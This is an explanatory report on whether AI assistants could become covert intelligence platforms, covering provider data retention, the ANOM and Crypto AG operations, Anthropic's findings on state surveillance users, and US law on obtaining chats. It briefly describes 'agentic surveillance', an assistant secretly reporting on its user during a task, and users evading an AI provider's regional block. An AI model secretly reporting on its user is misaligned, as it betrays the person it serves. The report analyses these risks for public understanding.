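# Could widely used AI assistants become covert intelligence collection platforms?

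## What AI assistants hold about their users, and what would count as covert collection

An AI assistant is a service that uses a language model to answer its users and may also act for them through the accounts and tools they connect to it. Well-known assistants include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta's Muse. The provider, which is the company that runs the assistant and its servers, receives everything users type and keeps much of it. Covert collection means gathering information about those users for a government without the users' knowledge, whether or not the law permits it. How much a government could gather this way depends on what information the provider receives and how long the provider keeps it.

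OpenAI told journalists in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying. DoNews reported the figures, relying on Bloomberg, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Some of these users now use agents, which keep working between conversations. OpenAI launched an agent called Dots for Pro subscribers in September 2026 and opened it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. Keverenge (2026) explained in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that a Dot told to monitor an internet bill continues to do so after the user closes the app. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that Dots can also sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager.

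Meta's rival product, Muse, gives each user a separate virtual machine (a simulated computer) in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse needs to connect to mail, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps. SiliconANGLE described this as far more than Facebook or Instagram can access.

### One request, step by step

A user who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT might upload a letter from their employer about sick leave and ask for a draft reply that fits the earlier emails on the subject.

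The user's device sends technical data along with the question. According to the May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the internet address, device identifiers, browser type and time of each request, and works out the user's general area from the address. It also collects the prompt, uploaded files, images, audio and data from connected services. A phone app can pass on more. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data its assistant can collect.

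Encryption protects all this as it crosses the network, but the provider's server decrypts it because the model needs readable text. Software there then adds to what the user typed. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The model may therefore receive the letter, some older remarks about the user's health, and several emails involving other people who have not agreed to this.

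The model then writes its answer, often after a good deal of intermediate text. Google counts these "thinking steps" among the data it collects. They could matter to an outsider because a model planning a tactful reply may write down what the user only hinted at, such as a fear of losing their job.

After an assistant replies, the provider has the conversation in its stored history, and parts of it can also remain elsewhere. Disconnecting Gmail ends ChatGPT's future access, but OpenAI warns that the chat still contains whatever ChatGPT took from the mailbox. Files saved to the user's library remain after the chat is deleted, as do saved memories, which OpenAI stores separately from the chat history. The user can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but OpenAI says the summary is incomplete.

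The provider also keeps some information that it infers about the user. Google's notice mentions "personalized insights" that Gemini generates from past chats. In a harmless example from OpenAI, its Atlas browser notes that the user regularly visits two particular sites to shop for specialty tea, although the user never typed this.

Agents add login credentials to the data that AI assistants hold. Gemini Spark, Google's agent, can work through a remote browser, and Google processes that browser's cookies, including those that keep the user signed in to websites. Anyone who copies one of these cookies can often enter the account without a password until the session expires, and see contents that the agent never read.

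Companies also keep copies of chats for safety. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Turning memory off does not stop what it calls limited safety uses in rare, high-risk situations. Google has human reviewers read some chats.

The two companies' published retention rules for personal accounts look like this:

| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
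|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 or 36 months, or no limit |
| After the user deletes a chat | OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties | Copies that human reviewers have read stay for up to three years |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | 72 hours |
| After the user disconnects an app | Chats keep what they took from it | Chats keep what they took from it |

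The ChatGPT retention periods come mostly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. They are company policy, and a court can override them. In 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, and OpenAI had to tell its users that the usual deletion rule no longer applied to some of them.

A government can obtain only what the provider has kept, and can use it against a person only if something links it to that person. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion in which Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, made both points. Providers do remove some of these links. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it broadens stored location to an area of more than three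 square kilometres with at least 1,000 users.

But removing the account name from a conversation probably does little to hide the user's identity, because conversations tend to contain identifying details. The *Washington Post* analysed almost 50,000 ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found medical details, family disputes, and more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers, according to Whizy Kim in the newsletter Tech Brew.

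### Why end-to-end encryption does not keep the provider out

People who use WhatsApp or Signal are used to a service whose operator cannot read their messages. These services use end-to-end encryption, which Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) describe in *How To Think About End-to-End Encryption and AI* as involving a sender, a recipient and the platform that carries their messages. The sender's device scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device has the secret key to unscramble it. The encryption is meant to guarantee that nobody else, including the platform, can learn anything about the content, even whether a message contains a given word. The guarantee does not cover who writes to whom, or when.

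End-to-end encryption would not hide a conversation with an AI assistant from the provider, because the provider is the recipient rather than an intermediary. The model runs on the provider's server and needs the user's question in readable form to answer it. A messaging company that receives a demand for the text of a chat can often reply truthfully that it has no readable copy, but an assistant provider usually can't say that about a chat in the user's history.

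The same difficulty arises when people use assistants with messaging apps. If one member of an encrypted group asks a cloud assistant to summarise the discussion, everyone's messages go to the assistant's provider, including those of members who have never used it. Google notes that it does not end-to-end encrypt messages that users create and send with the Gemini app. Knodel and colleagues conclude that processing messages with AI may be compatible with end-to-end encryption only under tight conditions. They say the model should run on the user's own device where possible. Where it can't, no third party may be able to see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content may be used only to fulfil that user's requests.

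The two ways to keep a provider from seeing users' data are to run a model small enough for the user's device, or to use a server with special processors meant to hide the data even from the machine's owner. Meta was building a version of Muse in which it could not see into the user's workspace, and hoped to release it before the end of 2026. The version it launched in September let Meta use the queries people sent to its models by default, though users could switch this off.

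### What Anthropic learned from its own users

The best evidence that assistant logs have intelligence value comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on accounts the company had banned. While investigating misuse of its model Claude, Anthropic learned a good deal about the daily work of state surveillance offices, because people in those offices had typed details of it into Claude.

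A local state security bureau in China used Claude to write daily briefings on dissidents and civil society groups abroad. It then wrote a manual on the procedure for colleagues, with a prompt that told the model to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. Anyone reading these requests as they came in would have known in advance which events the bureau was watching. In a linked case, a police academy student used the model to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive summonses and close monitoring of a person's movements. In a separate operation against religious communities, one user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

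Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it tied, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Both units fed a central case-management system called Arman. Anthropic could describe what a subject's file in it contained: national ID, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". One unit had given Claude the system's source code so that the model could build a web interface for it. The same organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. A foreign intelligence service would normally have to work hard to get information like this, which an American company held in its logs.

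In another case from the same report, staff of three Iranian state propaganda institutions got around Anthropic's block on access from Iran by registering with foreign phone numbers and services that disguise a user's location. They then repeatedly named their cities, employers and roles in conversation. If people with professional reasons for secrecy do this, ordinary users are unlikely to be more careful.

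Anthropic made the attributions itself, with confidence ranging from high to low, and it chose its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such use is. A provider also sees only what passes through its servers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a national interception system, but the finished system runs on local models, and Anthropic's account describes its design, not its output. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that some actors had moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards hindered them. A person who runs such a model on their own machine leaves no log with a provider, but few of ChatGPT's billion users are likely to do this.

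### Drawing the line around covert collection

Anthropic shared some of its findings with authorities. This comes close to covert collection, because the users didn't know and a government may well have ended up with information about them. It falls outside the definition because Anthropic gathered the material to enforce its own rules, not on a government's behalf. That distinction weakens once officials begin to suggest what a provider should look for. Other companies also allow themselves to share data this way. OpenAI, for example, may give personal data to government authorities without an order if it determines, in its "sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law.

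Secret collection can be lawful. A judge may approve a demand for a suspect's chats and add a gag order, a legal ban on telling the user or the public about it. Malian law requires a court order before certain surveillance records can be disclosed, but according to Anthropic, the consultant on the Malian system removed that check from the component that writes dossiers, at the operator's request. A person under surveillance would notice no difference between the two cases, but only the first required approval from someone outside the agency.

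The same system also combines bulk and targeted collection. Its lower layer collects in bulk, gathering call records, text messages and voice traffic from roughly 25 million SIM cards to be sorted later. Its upper layer is targeted, letting an officer enter any phone number and receive a dossier on its owner. Mali had to build the lower layer, but AI providers already have something like it because they store all their users' conversations for commercial reasons. A government needs only a way to query that store. It can ask about a named account, or it can run a reverse search to find which users typed a particular prompt. In a reverse search, the provider may have to search the conversations of a great many people to find one.

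A government has five main routes to the data, and they touch the path of a request at different points:

- A disclosure order obliges the provider to hand over data that it already holds or receives. It reaches history, files and memories, but nothing that the provider has already erased.
- A capability order obliges the provider to build or keep the technical means of giving access. The British form is the technical capability notice. Such an order can undo a protective design, for instance by forbidding a form of encryption that would lock the provider out.
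- An agency can secretly own or control the product, as police forces have done with encrypted phones. It then needs no order against the provider, because it is the provider.
- Someone can instruct the assistant to report on its user while it still does the user's task. This is agentic surveillance, which researchers have begun to test in experiments, and it reaches whatever the user has connected.
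- A government can go around the provider, by breaking into its servers, infecting the user's device, stealing a password or watching the network traffic.

These routes can overlap. A capability order might, for example, require a provider to make its own assistant do the reporting.

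## Communication products that police and spies secretly ran or broke into

Police forces that secretly ran or broke into communication services later had to defend their evidence in court, so the public record of these operations is unusually full. Much of it concerns ANOM, a brand of encrypted phone that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) controlled from 2018 to 2021 in Operation Trojan Shield.

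### How ANOM worked

ANOM replaced an earlier company, Phantom Secure, which had sold encrypted phones to criminal groups such as the Sinaloa drug cartel until US prosecutors shut it down. According to American University's *The FBI’s Operation Trojan Shield*, the FBI persuaded a Phantom Secure employee to become an informant and used that person as the front for a new company. ERR News' *FBI controversial smartphone sting operation led to nearly 30 arrests in Estonia* instead reports that a fugitive from Phantom Secure approached the FBI and offered to build a similar service as bait in exchange for immunity. Either way, the FBI gained a seller whom criminals already trusted, which it would have struggled to create.

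The FBI wanted only criminals to buy the phones. It relied on well-known underworld figures, whom an FBI affidavit called "influencers", to recommend them. A buyer was supposed to have an existing criminal relationship with the seller or a strong enough reputation among criminals. The rule also helped sales, because a phone that police officers couldn't easily buy seemed safer. 404 Media's *Sellers of Anom, the FBI's Secret Backdoored Phone, Plead Guilty* quotes a message the FBI collected, in which one seller wrote, "If you really want to be secure there is only one word. ANOM." A six-month package cost up to $2,000.

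Many of the people doing this work seem to have been deceived too. Veli-Pekka Hämäläinen, a journalist at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told ERR's programme that ANOM's staff did not know its true purpose. "Alex", one of the largest resellers in Europe, said he did not know it either.

The phone was a modified Google Pixel. Typing a code into its calculator app opened the secret messenger, and a second code wiped the data in an emergency. The phone could not make ordinary voice calls, supposedly because police could tap them. This helped the FBI, because users instead typed long messages or sent photographs, sometimes of themselves or their identity documents.

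A message took the following route:

1. The user pressed "send", and the app encrypted the message and delivered it to the recipient as promised.
2. The app also created a second message that the sender could not see. It contained a copy of the first along with extra data about it, as Balani (2026), in *AN0M in the High Court*, explains. In an affidavit, the FBI agent Nicholas Cheviron described a master key that attached itself to each message so that police could decrypt it.
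3. The copy went to a server called iBot, which from the summer of 2019 stood in a European Union country. The FBI decrypted the copies in temporary storage there, encrypted them again and passed them on. These are the facts that German courts accepted, according to a legal commentary, *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?*
4. Officials in that country sent the data to the FBI several times a week under a legal assistance treaty.
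5. The FBI shared the messages with the countries they concerned. German federal police could read those with a link to Germany on a web platform, two or three days late.

ANOM messages were end-to-end encrypted, but the encryption did not protect users from the police because the app secretly made the police one of the recipients.

The operation needed a third country because the FBI could not lawfully monitor people in the United States this way. American law generally requires a warrant for a wiretap, based on grounds for suspecting particular people, and the FBI had no such grounds for unknown buyers. The Star's *The FBI’s encrypted phone sting spied on thousands of criminals worldwide* describes the United States as the one country off limits to the investigating agents. It is less clear how well the FBI kept American phones out. Criminal Legal News reported that the FBI at first called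 it nearly impossible to tell whether a phone was in the United States. Documents later showed that ANOM had been recording accurate GPS positions, although its sellers had promised users that nobody could locate them that way.

By the end, ANOM had sold more than 12,000 phones to over 300 criminal groups in more than 100 countries, and the FBI had collected about 27 million messages. Police made more than 800 arrests in 16 countries and seized eight tons of cocaine, 250 firearms and over $48 million. Balani gives a separate Australian count of 921 phones distributed in the country and about 28 million messages sent to the Australian police server.

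The foreign court's permission expired on 7 June 2021, and the FBI announced the operation the next day. The FBI said its reasons for stopping included the approaching renewal of wiretap authorisations and the operation's success. According to the affidavit, which Gizmodo quoted, one goal was to "shake the confidence in this entire industry", which would work only if criminals found out about the operation.

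### What the Lithuanian judge was not told

For years the FBI refused to name the third country, at that country's request. In September 2025, reporters in several countries identified it as Lithuania and described leaked correspondence between Lithuanian officials and the FBI. According to LRT's *FBI-run encrypted phone data was stored on server in Lithuania* (2025), a judge in Vilnius signed an order on 3 October 2019 that let police copy a server in Šiauliai. The order described the server as used by international criminal groups and did not mention that law enforcement controlled it. The FBI had disclosed this in its first draft of the request, but Lithuanian officials suggested leaving it out.

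*Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, by the German lawyers Althaus and Samek (2025), adds details from the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*'s reporting. Lithuanian police had rented the server themselves for the FBI, so the judge unknowingly authorised them to copy their own machine. Officials also removed any indication that the copying would amount to continuous surveillance. The FBI maintains that it acted lawfully, and Lithuania's prosecutors declined to comment, citing confidentiality.

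Germany's highest courts had admitted ANOM evidence before these details came out. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled that German courts should presume that foreign authorities acted lawfully unless reliable facts suggest otherwise. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) took the same view on 23 September, six days before the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* published its story. Althaus and Samek object that defendants cannot produce facts to rebut this presumption because the authorities keep the procedure secret.

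The leak did come up in a later German case. A regional court in Fulda had acquitted three men of some drug charges because it could not check how the FBI had obtained the chats. In February 2026 the BGH overturned those acquittals and ordered a new trial. One defendant's lawyer had asked the BGH to investigate whether officials had deceived the Lithuanian judges. The BGH replied that it could not gather such evidence on appeal and left the matter to the new trial court.

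Estonia's Supreme Court also admitted ANOM evidence in early 2025, finding no reason to doubt the US authorities. At least two people convicted there have since complained to European courts, relying on the leaked correspondence.

In Australia, defendants argued that police had illegally intercepted their messages, but the South Australian courts disagreed. According to the High Court of Australia's *CD & Anor v. Director of Public Prosecutions (SA) & Anor*, the appeal court treated the iBot server as an "intended recipient" of each message. On this reasoning, the police had intercepted nothing, because the app had addressed a message to them.

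The High Court of Australia agreed in November 2024 to hear an appeal. Two weeks later the government introduced a bill declaring that the police had not intercepted the messages and had obtained them lawfully. The law was in force by 11 December. In *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025), all the judges upheld it. That made the appeal moot, so the court never decided whether the copying had been legal under the law in force when police did it.

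### Suspecting a person or suspecting a phone

The police justify ANOM mainly by who its customers were. The BGH accepted that the FBI had not carried out groundless mass surveillance and called the operation a permissible investigative ruse. In a later decision, the BGH supported this view by citing the phones' design, as they had an emergency wipe code and no functions beyond the secret messenger. Ago Leis, head of the organised crime bureau of Estonia's Central Criminal Police, said that every Estonian conversation his officers received concerned the drug trade. American University's article adds that the FBI reached these groups without weakening the phones that everyone else uses.

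Defence lawyers reply that police monitored thousands of people before suspecting any of them of a particular crime. German law normally requires such a suspicion before police may tap a phone. The commentary on the German rulings argues that the courts replaced suspicion of a person with suspicion of an object. By the same logic, it adds, holding a numbered bank account in the Cayman Islands would be enough to make someone a money laundering suspect.

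This dispute depends partly on whether the FBI kept ordinary people out, and the evidence is mixed. Alex said he never asked buyers their names or what they wanted the phones for, and his customers included lawyers, politicians and people cheating on their wives. Leis said police had not found a single lover among the users. Alex had admitted to aiding drug trafficking and had reason to make his customers sound harmless, while Leis was defending evidence his own force had used. The price and the sales method probably kept most ordinary people away, but neither man's account shows how many of the 12,000 phones went to people who had committed no crime.

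### Crypto AG

Intelligence agencies had used the same method against governments for decades. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several Latin American military regimes. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company. Greg Miller revealed the full story in the *Washington Post* in 2020. His joint investigation with the German broadcaster ZDF drew on an internal CIA history.

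Crypto AG's machines scrambled messages, so customers saw nothing wrong. But American cryptologists had helped design weaknesses into many models, which let the agencies break the codes far faster than anyone else could. The Soviet Union and China distrusted the company's Western ties and never became customers.

Only a few people at Crypto AG knew who owned it, and some employees who didn't know nearly ruined the operation by doing their jobs well. An engineer, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines, and the company fired him in 1977 after the US National Security Agency complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the operation. The BND sold its share soon afterwards because it feared exposure, and the CIA remained the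 owner until 2018.

### EncroChat and Sky ECC

Police can also obtain messages without owning the company that provides the service. EncroChat and Sky ECC were independent businesses that sold encrypted phones, which criminals used heavily.

French investigators installed malware on the phones of EncroChat's customers. Lassalle and Lannier's *EncroChat* reports more than 66,000 users. The operation collected about 120 million messages, according to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*. EncroChat discovered the intrusion in June 2020 and told its customers to throw their phones away, a warning that a company owned by the police would not give.

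The attack on Sky ECC took longer. French investigators began intercepting its traffic after Belgium and the Netherlands asked for help in 2018, and the three countries formed a joint team in 2019. Courthouse News reported that they gained full access to the servers in 2020 and 2021 and took millions of messages. An opinion article in Computer Weekly describes how a push notification could make a phone secretly send its encryption keys to the police.

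Courts have disagreed about whether this evidence can be used. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that judges should exclude it if defendants cannot comment on it effectively, according to the legal charity Fair Trials. In June 2025 France's highest court decided that French police must notify another EU state when they hack or intercept phones on its territory, and that courts could exclude the evidence if police do not, according to Computer Weekly. A Berlin court excluded EncroChat messages, although Germany's Federal Court of Justice has held that such data can be used.

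In January 2026 a court in València acquitted defendants in a Sky ECC case after their lawyers could not obtain the raw data. French and Spanish police had each filtered the messages before the trial, and Spanish investigators had put the files on a USB stick without recording a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. Computer Weekly reported that the court found nothing to guarantee that the files were authentic and complete. Chats from an AI provider could raise the same problem if police gave a court only selected extracts.

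Users have had less success suing the agencies. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) lists a February judgment in a Sky ECC user's case against Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agencies for police and judicial cooperation. The claim that the agencies had mishandled users' data failed for lack of proof.

### What a secret owner needs, and whether an assistant provides it

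In both ANOM and Crypto AG, an agency controlled the supplier, customers couldn't see what the product did with their messages, and few people inside the company knew the truth. The agencies also had some legal basis for what they did and could act on what they learned without revealing the source. Applying these conditions to AI assistants involves some guesswork, because the precedents are phones and cipher machines.

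**Control of the supplier.** An agency would find it very hard to buy a company like OpenAI or Google in secret, because they are so large and so many investors and regulators watch them. Secretly controlling a small provider would be much easier. Anyone can build an assistant on a freely available model, or pay a large company for access to its model and put their own app on top. An agency could advertise this kind of assistant as a private alternative for people who distrust the big providers. It might attract only thousands of users, but ANOM had only about 12,000 phones, and people who chose a "private" assistant would be more likely than most to have something to hide.

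**Customers who cannot inspect the product.** An assistant meets this condition better than ANOM did. ANOM's hidden copying took place on the customer's phone, where an expert could in principle have found it. Journalists at Motherboard bought some of the phones secondhand and examined them. A cloud assistant's server can make a second copy of a conversation without changing anything on the user's device. Outside researchers constantly test popular assistants and might notice an app contacting a strange address, but they would not see someone copying the provider's database. They could check the server only if the provider gave them a way to verify its software.

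A mass-market assistant differs most from ANOM in the legal basis for monitoring its users. German courts accepted the monitoring of every ANOM user because the phones were made for criminals and had almost no innocent use. That is not true of a service with a billion users who ask about recipes and sick leave. The FBI also had to exclude the United States from its monitoring, but the largest American assistants have many users there.

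These limits matter more to police than to spies, who rarely need a court to accept their evidence. The CIA did not need permission to own Crypto AG from the countries whose messages it read. The law can also change quickly, as it did in Australia while the defendants' appeal was pending. The South Australian argument about intended recipients might apply even better to an assistant than to a phone, since an assistant's user is writing to the provider. A court might still reject that argument if the provider had lied about its identity.

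ANOM depended on many people keeping quiet. HSToday reported that more than 100 agents and analysts and 80 linguists worked on the operation, and police in many other countries also knew about it. But these people worked for law enforcement, and the company's own staff apparently did not know.

At a large AI provider, engineers who run the servers and security teams who watch for data leaks might notice if data were being secretly copied. Managers could disguise this as routine copying for safety review, since the employees who maintain that system may not know who eventually reads the results. An agency would also need fewer analysts today, because language models can do much of the sorting and translation. The Chinese and Iranian offices that Anthropic caught were already using Claude for similar work.

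For several months, the Estonian police used what they learned from ANOM without exposing the source. In February 2021 they caught smugglers collecting five kilograms of cocaine from a car. Two of the smugglers' associates used ANOM to discuss what had gone wrong. They considered wiping their phones but didn't, because they still trusted them. By contrast, after a bombing at a Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan described Libya's messages so specifically that some of Crypto AG's customers became suspicious of their machines.

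Criminal trials make it harder to hide who runs a product, because prosecutors eventually have to explain where their evidence came from. ANOM lasted about three years, while Crypto AG lasted almost fifty under agencies that had little reason to take what they learned to court. A secretly run assistant could therefore last much longer if an agency used it for intelligence rather than prosecutions.

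Popularity also makes secrecy harder, because more people watch for signs of interference. The British government tried to keep an encryption order against Apple secret, but a tribunal ruled in November 2026 that it could no longer do so. The judges said that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*).

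## How police obtain stored conversations with assistants

Police can read someone's conversations with an AI assistant by looking on the person's phone or ordering the provider to hand over its copy, without secretly running a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which a suspect consented to a phone search and police found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The FBI has used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok from its developer, xAI. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that the *Washington Post* found at least 12 US cases in two years in which chatbot logs served as evidence.

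People usually know when police have taken their phone. They may never learn that police have approached the provider.

### What each kind of demand yields

The main US law on these demands is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. It protects the content of messages more strongly than records about the account. If it applies to AI assistants, which courts have not settled, investigators have these options:

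| Demand | Who approves it | What investigators must show | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, payment details, login times and internet addresses |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records are relevant and material | Other account records as well, but not chats |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | Prompts, answers and files |
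| Emergency request | The provider | A danger of death or serious injury | Data the provider thinks necessary to prevent the harm |

OpenAI's policy on government requests, in force since January 2026, follows this scheme and requires a warrant for content. The agency must also identify the account and the period it wants. xAI's policy asks for "appropriate legal process" and gives subpoenas, court orders and warrants as examples, but does not specify which it requires for chats.

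In an emergency, an officer has to explain the danger and why there is no time to get a warrant. The law allows the provider to help but does not require it to.

Federal law does not require investigators with a warrant to tell the account holder, so users depend on the provider to warn them. OpenAI promises to warn users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids it. Investigators who want secrecy therefore also ask a judge for a gag order. The judge can grant one if there is reason to believe that a warning would endanger someone, lead the suspect to flee or destroy evidence, expose witnesses to intimidation, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. OpenAI notifies the user when the gag order expires, but by then the police already have the chats and the user can no longer ask a court to stop the disclosure.

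OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and requires an order authorised by a judge under Irish law. Police from other countries usually have to go through diplomatic channels, although OpenAI may answer some foreign orders directly. In Canada, police can require a company to preserve data without asking a judge first, but they generally need an order from a judge or justice to obtain it, as the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*.

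### Does the Stored Communications Act cover a chatbot?

Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed. It covers services that let people send electronic communications and services that store or process data for the public. Email fits easily, but someone using ChatGPT is writing to a computer rather than another person.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues that this makes no difference. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026), she points out that visiting a website also means exchanging data with a computer, and that courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have also counted search queries as "contents", the category for which police need a warrant. She concludes that both prompts and answers fall under the Act. The government seems to agree, since a federal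 agent cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI in 2025, but Pfefferkorn admits that the agent may have just copied a standard form.

Lawyers on a panel at a 2026 privacy conference also thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. They acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

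CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that in December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act covers ChatGPT. OpenAI had cited the Act to keep a mass shooter's chats sealed in lawsuits over the killings. The finding is weaker than a ruling that the Act does not cover ChatGPT. The dispute was about public access to documents in a civil case, and OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy. Police or prosecutors could still cite the decision to seek chats without a warrant.

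A ruling that the Act does not cover AI providers would also remove its general ban on their voluntarily disclosing the content of users' messages. But the government has its own reasons to want these providers covered, because the Act lets a judge in Maine issue a warrant to a company in California and contains the rules on gag orders and preservation requests.

### Does the Constitution protect chats?

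The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. This protection matters even if the Stored Communications Act already requires a warrant, because Congress can change the Act. Courts can also exclude evidence obtained in violation of the Fourth Amendment, with some exceptions, while the Act gives defendants no right to have chats excluded from a trial when police break its rules.

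The main difficulty for users is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to bank records in 1976 and later to the phone numbers people dial. Applied literally, it would remove that protection from every chat with an assistant, because the user sends every word to the provider.

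Courts have since narrowed the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that police need a warrant for emails stored with an internet provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected phone location records. It reasoned that these records reveal a great deal about a person's life and people can hardly avoid creating them, because a phone is indispensable in modern society.

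The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that federal courts apparently had not yet decided whether chat histories have similar protection. In June, the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) strengthened the argument that they do. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had obtained location records from Google, and the court ruled 6–3 that this was a search. The majority compared the records to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

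A letter that someone drafts with ChatGPT looks much like a document in this sense, but a factual question looks more like a web search, and judges disagree about whether searches are private. Colorado's highest court has ruled that Google searches are, while Pennsylvania's disagreed. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented in *Chatrie*, considered search history clearly within the third-party doctrine but warned that the majority's reasoning might protect it.

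Police might also argue that users give up their privacy when a company trains its models on their chats. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) reports that Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, raised this possibility. The panel that Perkins Coie describes worried about plug-ins and agents, because they can spread a user's data among several companies.

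*Chatrie* makes both arguments harder to make. Google's users had to switch on the location feature themselves, but the court refused to decide people's rights "app-by-app, feature-by-feature". The majority also relied on the fact that those users did not really want Google to see or use their movements. People who write to an assistant do want the provider's model to use what they write, even if they don't want its staff to read it. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, in its advisory *Chatrie v. United States*, answers that processing by a technology company is different from sharing in the ordinary sense. That seems the better reading of the decision, but no court has to adopt it yet.

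### How two odd prompts led to a warrant

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data came from Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), a branch of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Brewster (2025) revealed the warrant in the Forbes article *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* after a court in Maine unsealed it.

HSI had been trying since 2019 to identify a man it believed helped run at least 15 dark-web forums containing child sexual abuse material. The forums had at least 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*. While chatting with an undercover agent, the man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and quoted some of his exchanges with it. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In another, ChatGPT wrote a poem in the style of Donald Trump about his love of the song "Y.M.C.A."

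These exchanges had nothing to do with the crimes, but they could help identify the account. Many people might ask about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but ChatGPT would be very unlikely to give two of them the same long answer, so OpenAI could tell whose account it was if it could find that answer in its records.

The warrant HSI obtained in September 2025 identified the user by the Sherlock Holmes prompt, its approximate date of 18 April 2025, and ChatGPT's responses. The Congressional Research Service, which quotes the warrant, says the warrant required the user's names, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for April 2025. Brewster reported that it also covered payment data and details of the user's other conversations. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* said the government had not asked for identifying information,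 which conflicts with both accounts.

OpenAI sent an Excel spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. HSI did not need it to identify the suspect. He had already told the agent that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he was having medical examinations. These and other clues led HSI to a 36-year-old man who had worked at a US air base in Germany.

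### From one user to everyone who typed a prompt

*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) argues that the HSI warrant was properly limited because investigators had good reason to suspect one person and enough text to make a mistaken match very unlikely. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt and its answers, it can probably list every account used to enter a particular prompt. Pfefferkorn calls a demand for such a list a "reverse prompt warrant".

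Police have made similar demands of search engines. After a suspected arson, for example, they might ask Google for a list of everyone who had searched for the building's address in the previous 15 days. Pfefferkorn points out that the list could include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

Prompts could expose more, because people explain to an assistant why they want something. Suppose someone breaks windows during a protest, and police ask a provider which users sought help planning a route there, writing a placard or finding a lawyer in case of arrest. Most of those users would have done nothing illegal. Pfefferkorn worries about similar demands concerning abortion, gender-affirming care and immigration status. Asking about these subjects can be lawful even where the conduct in question is not.

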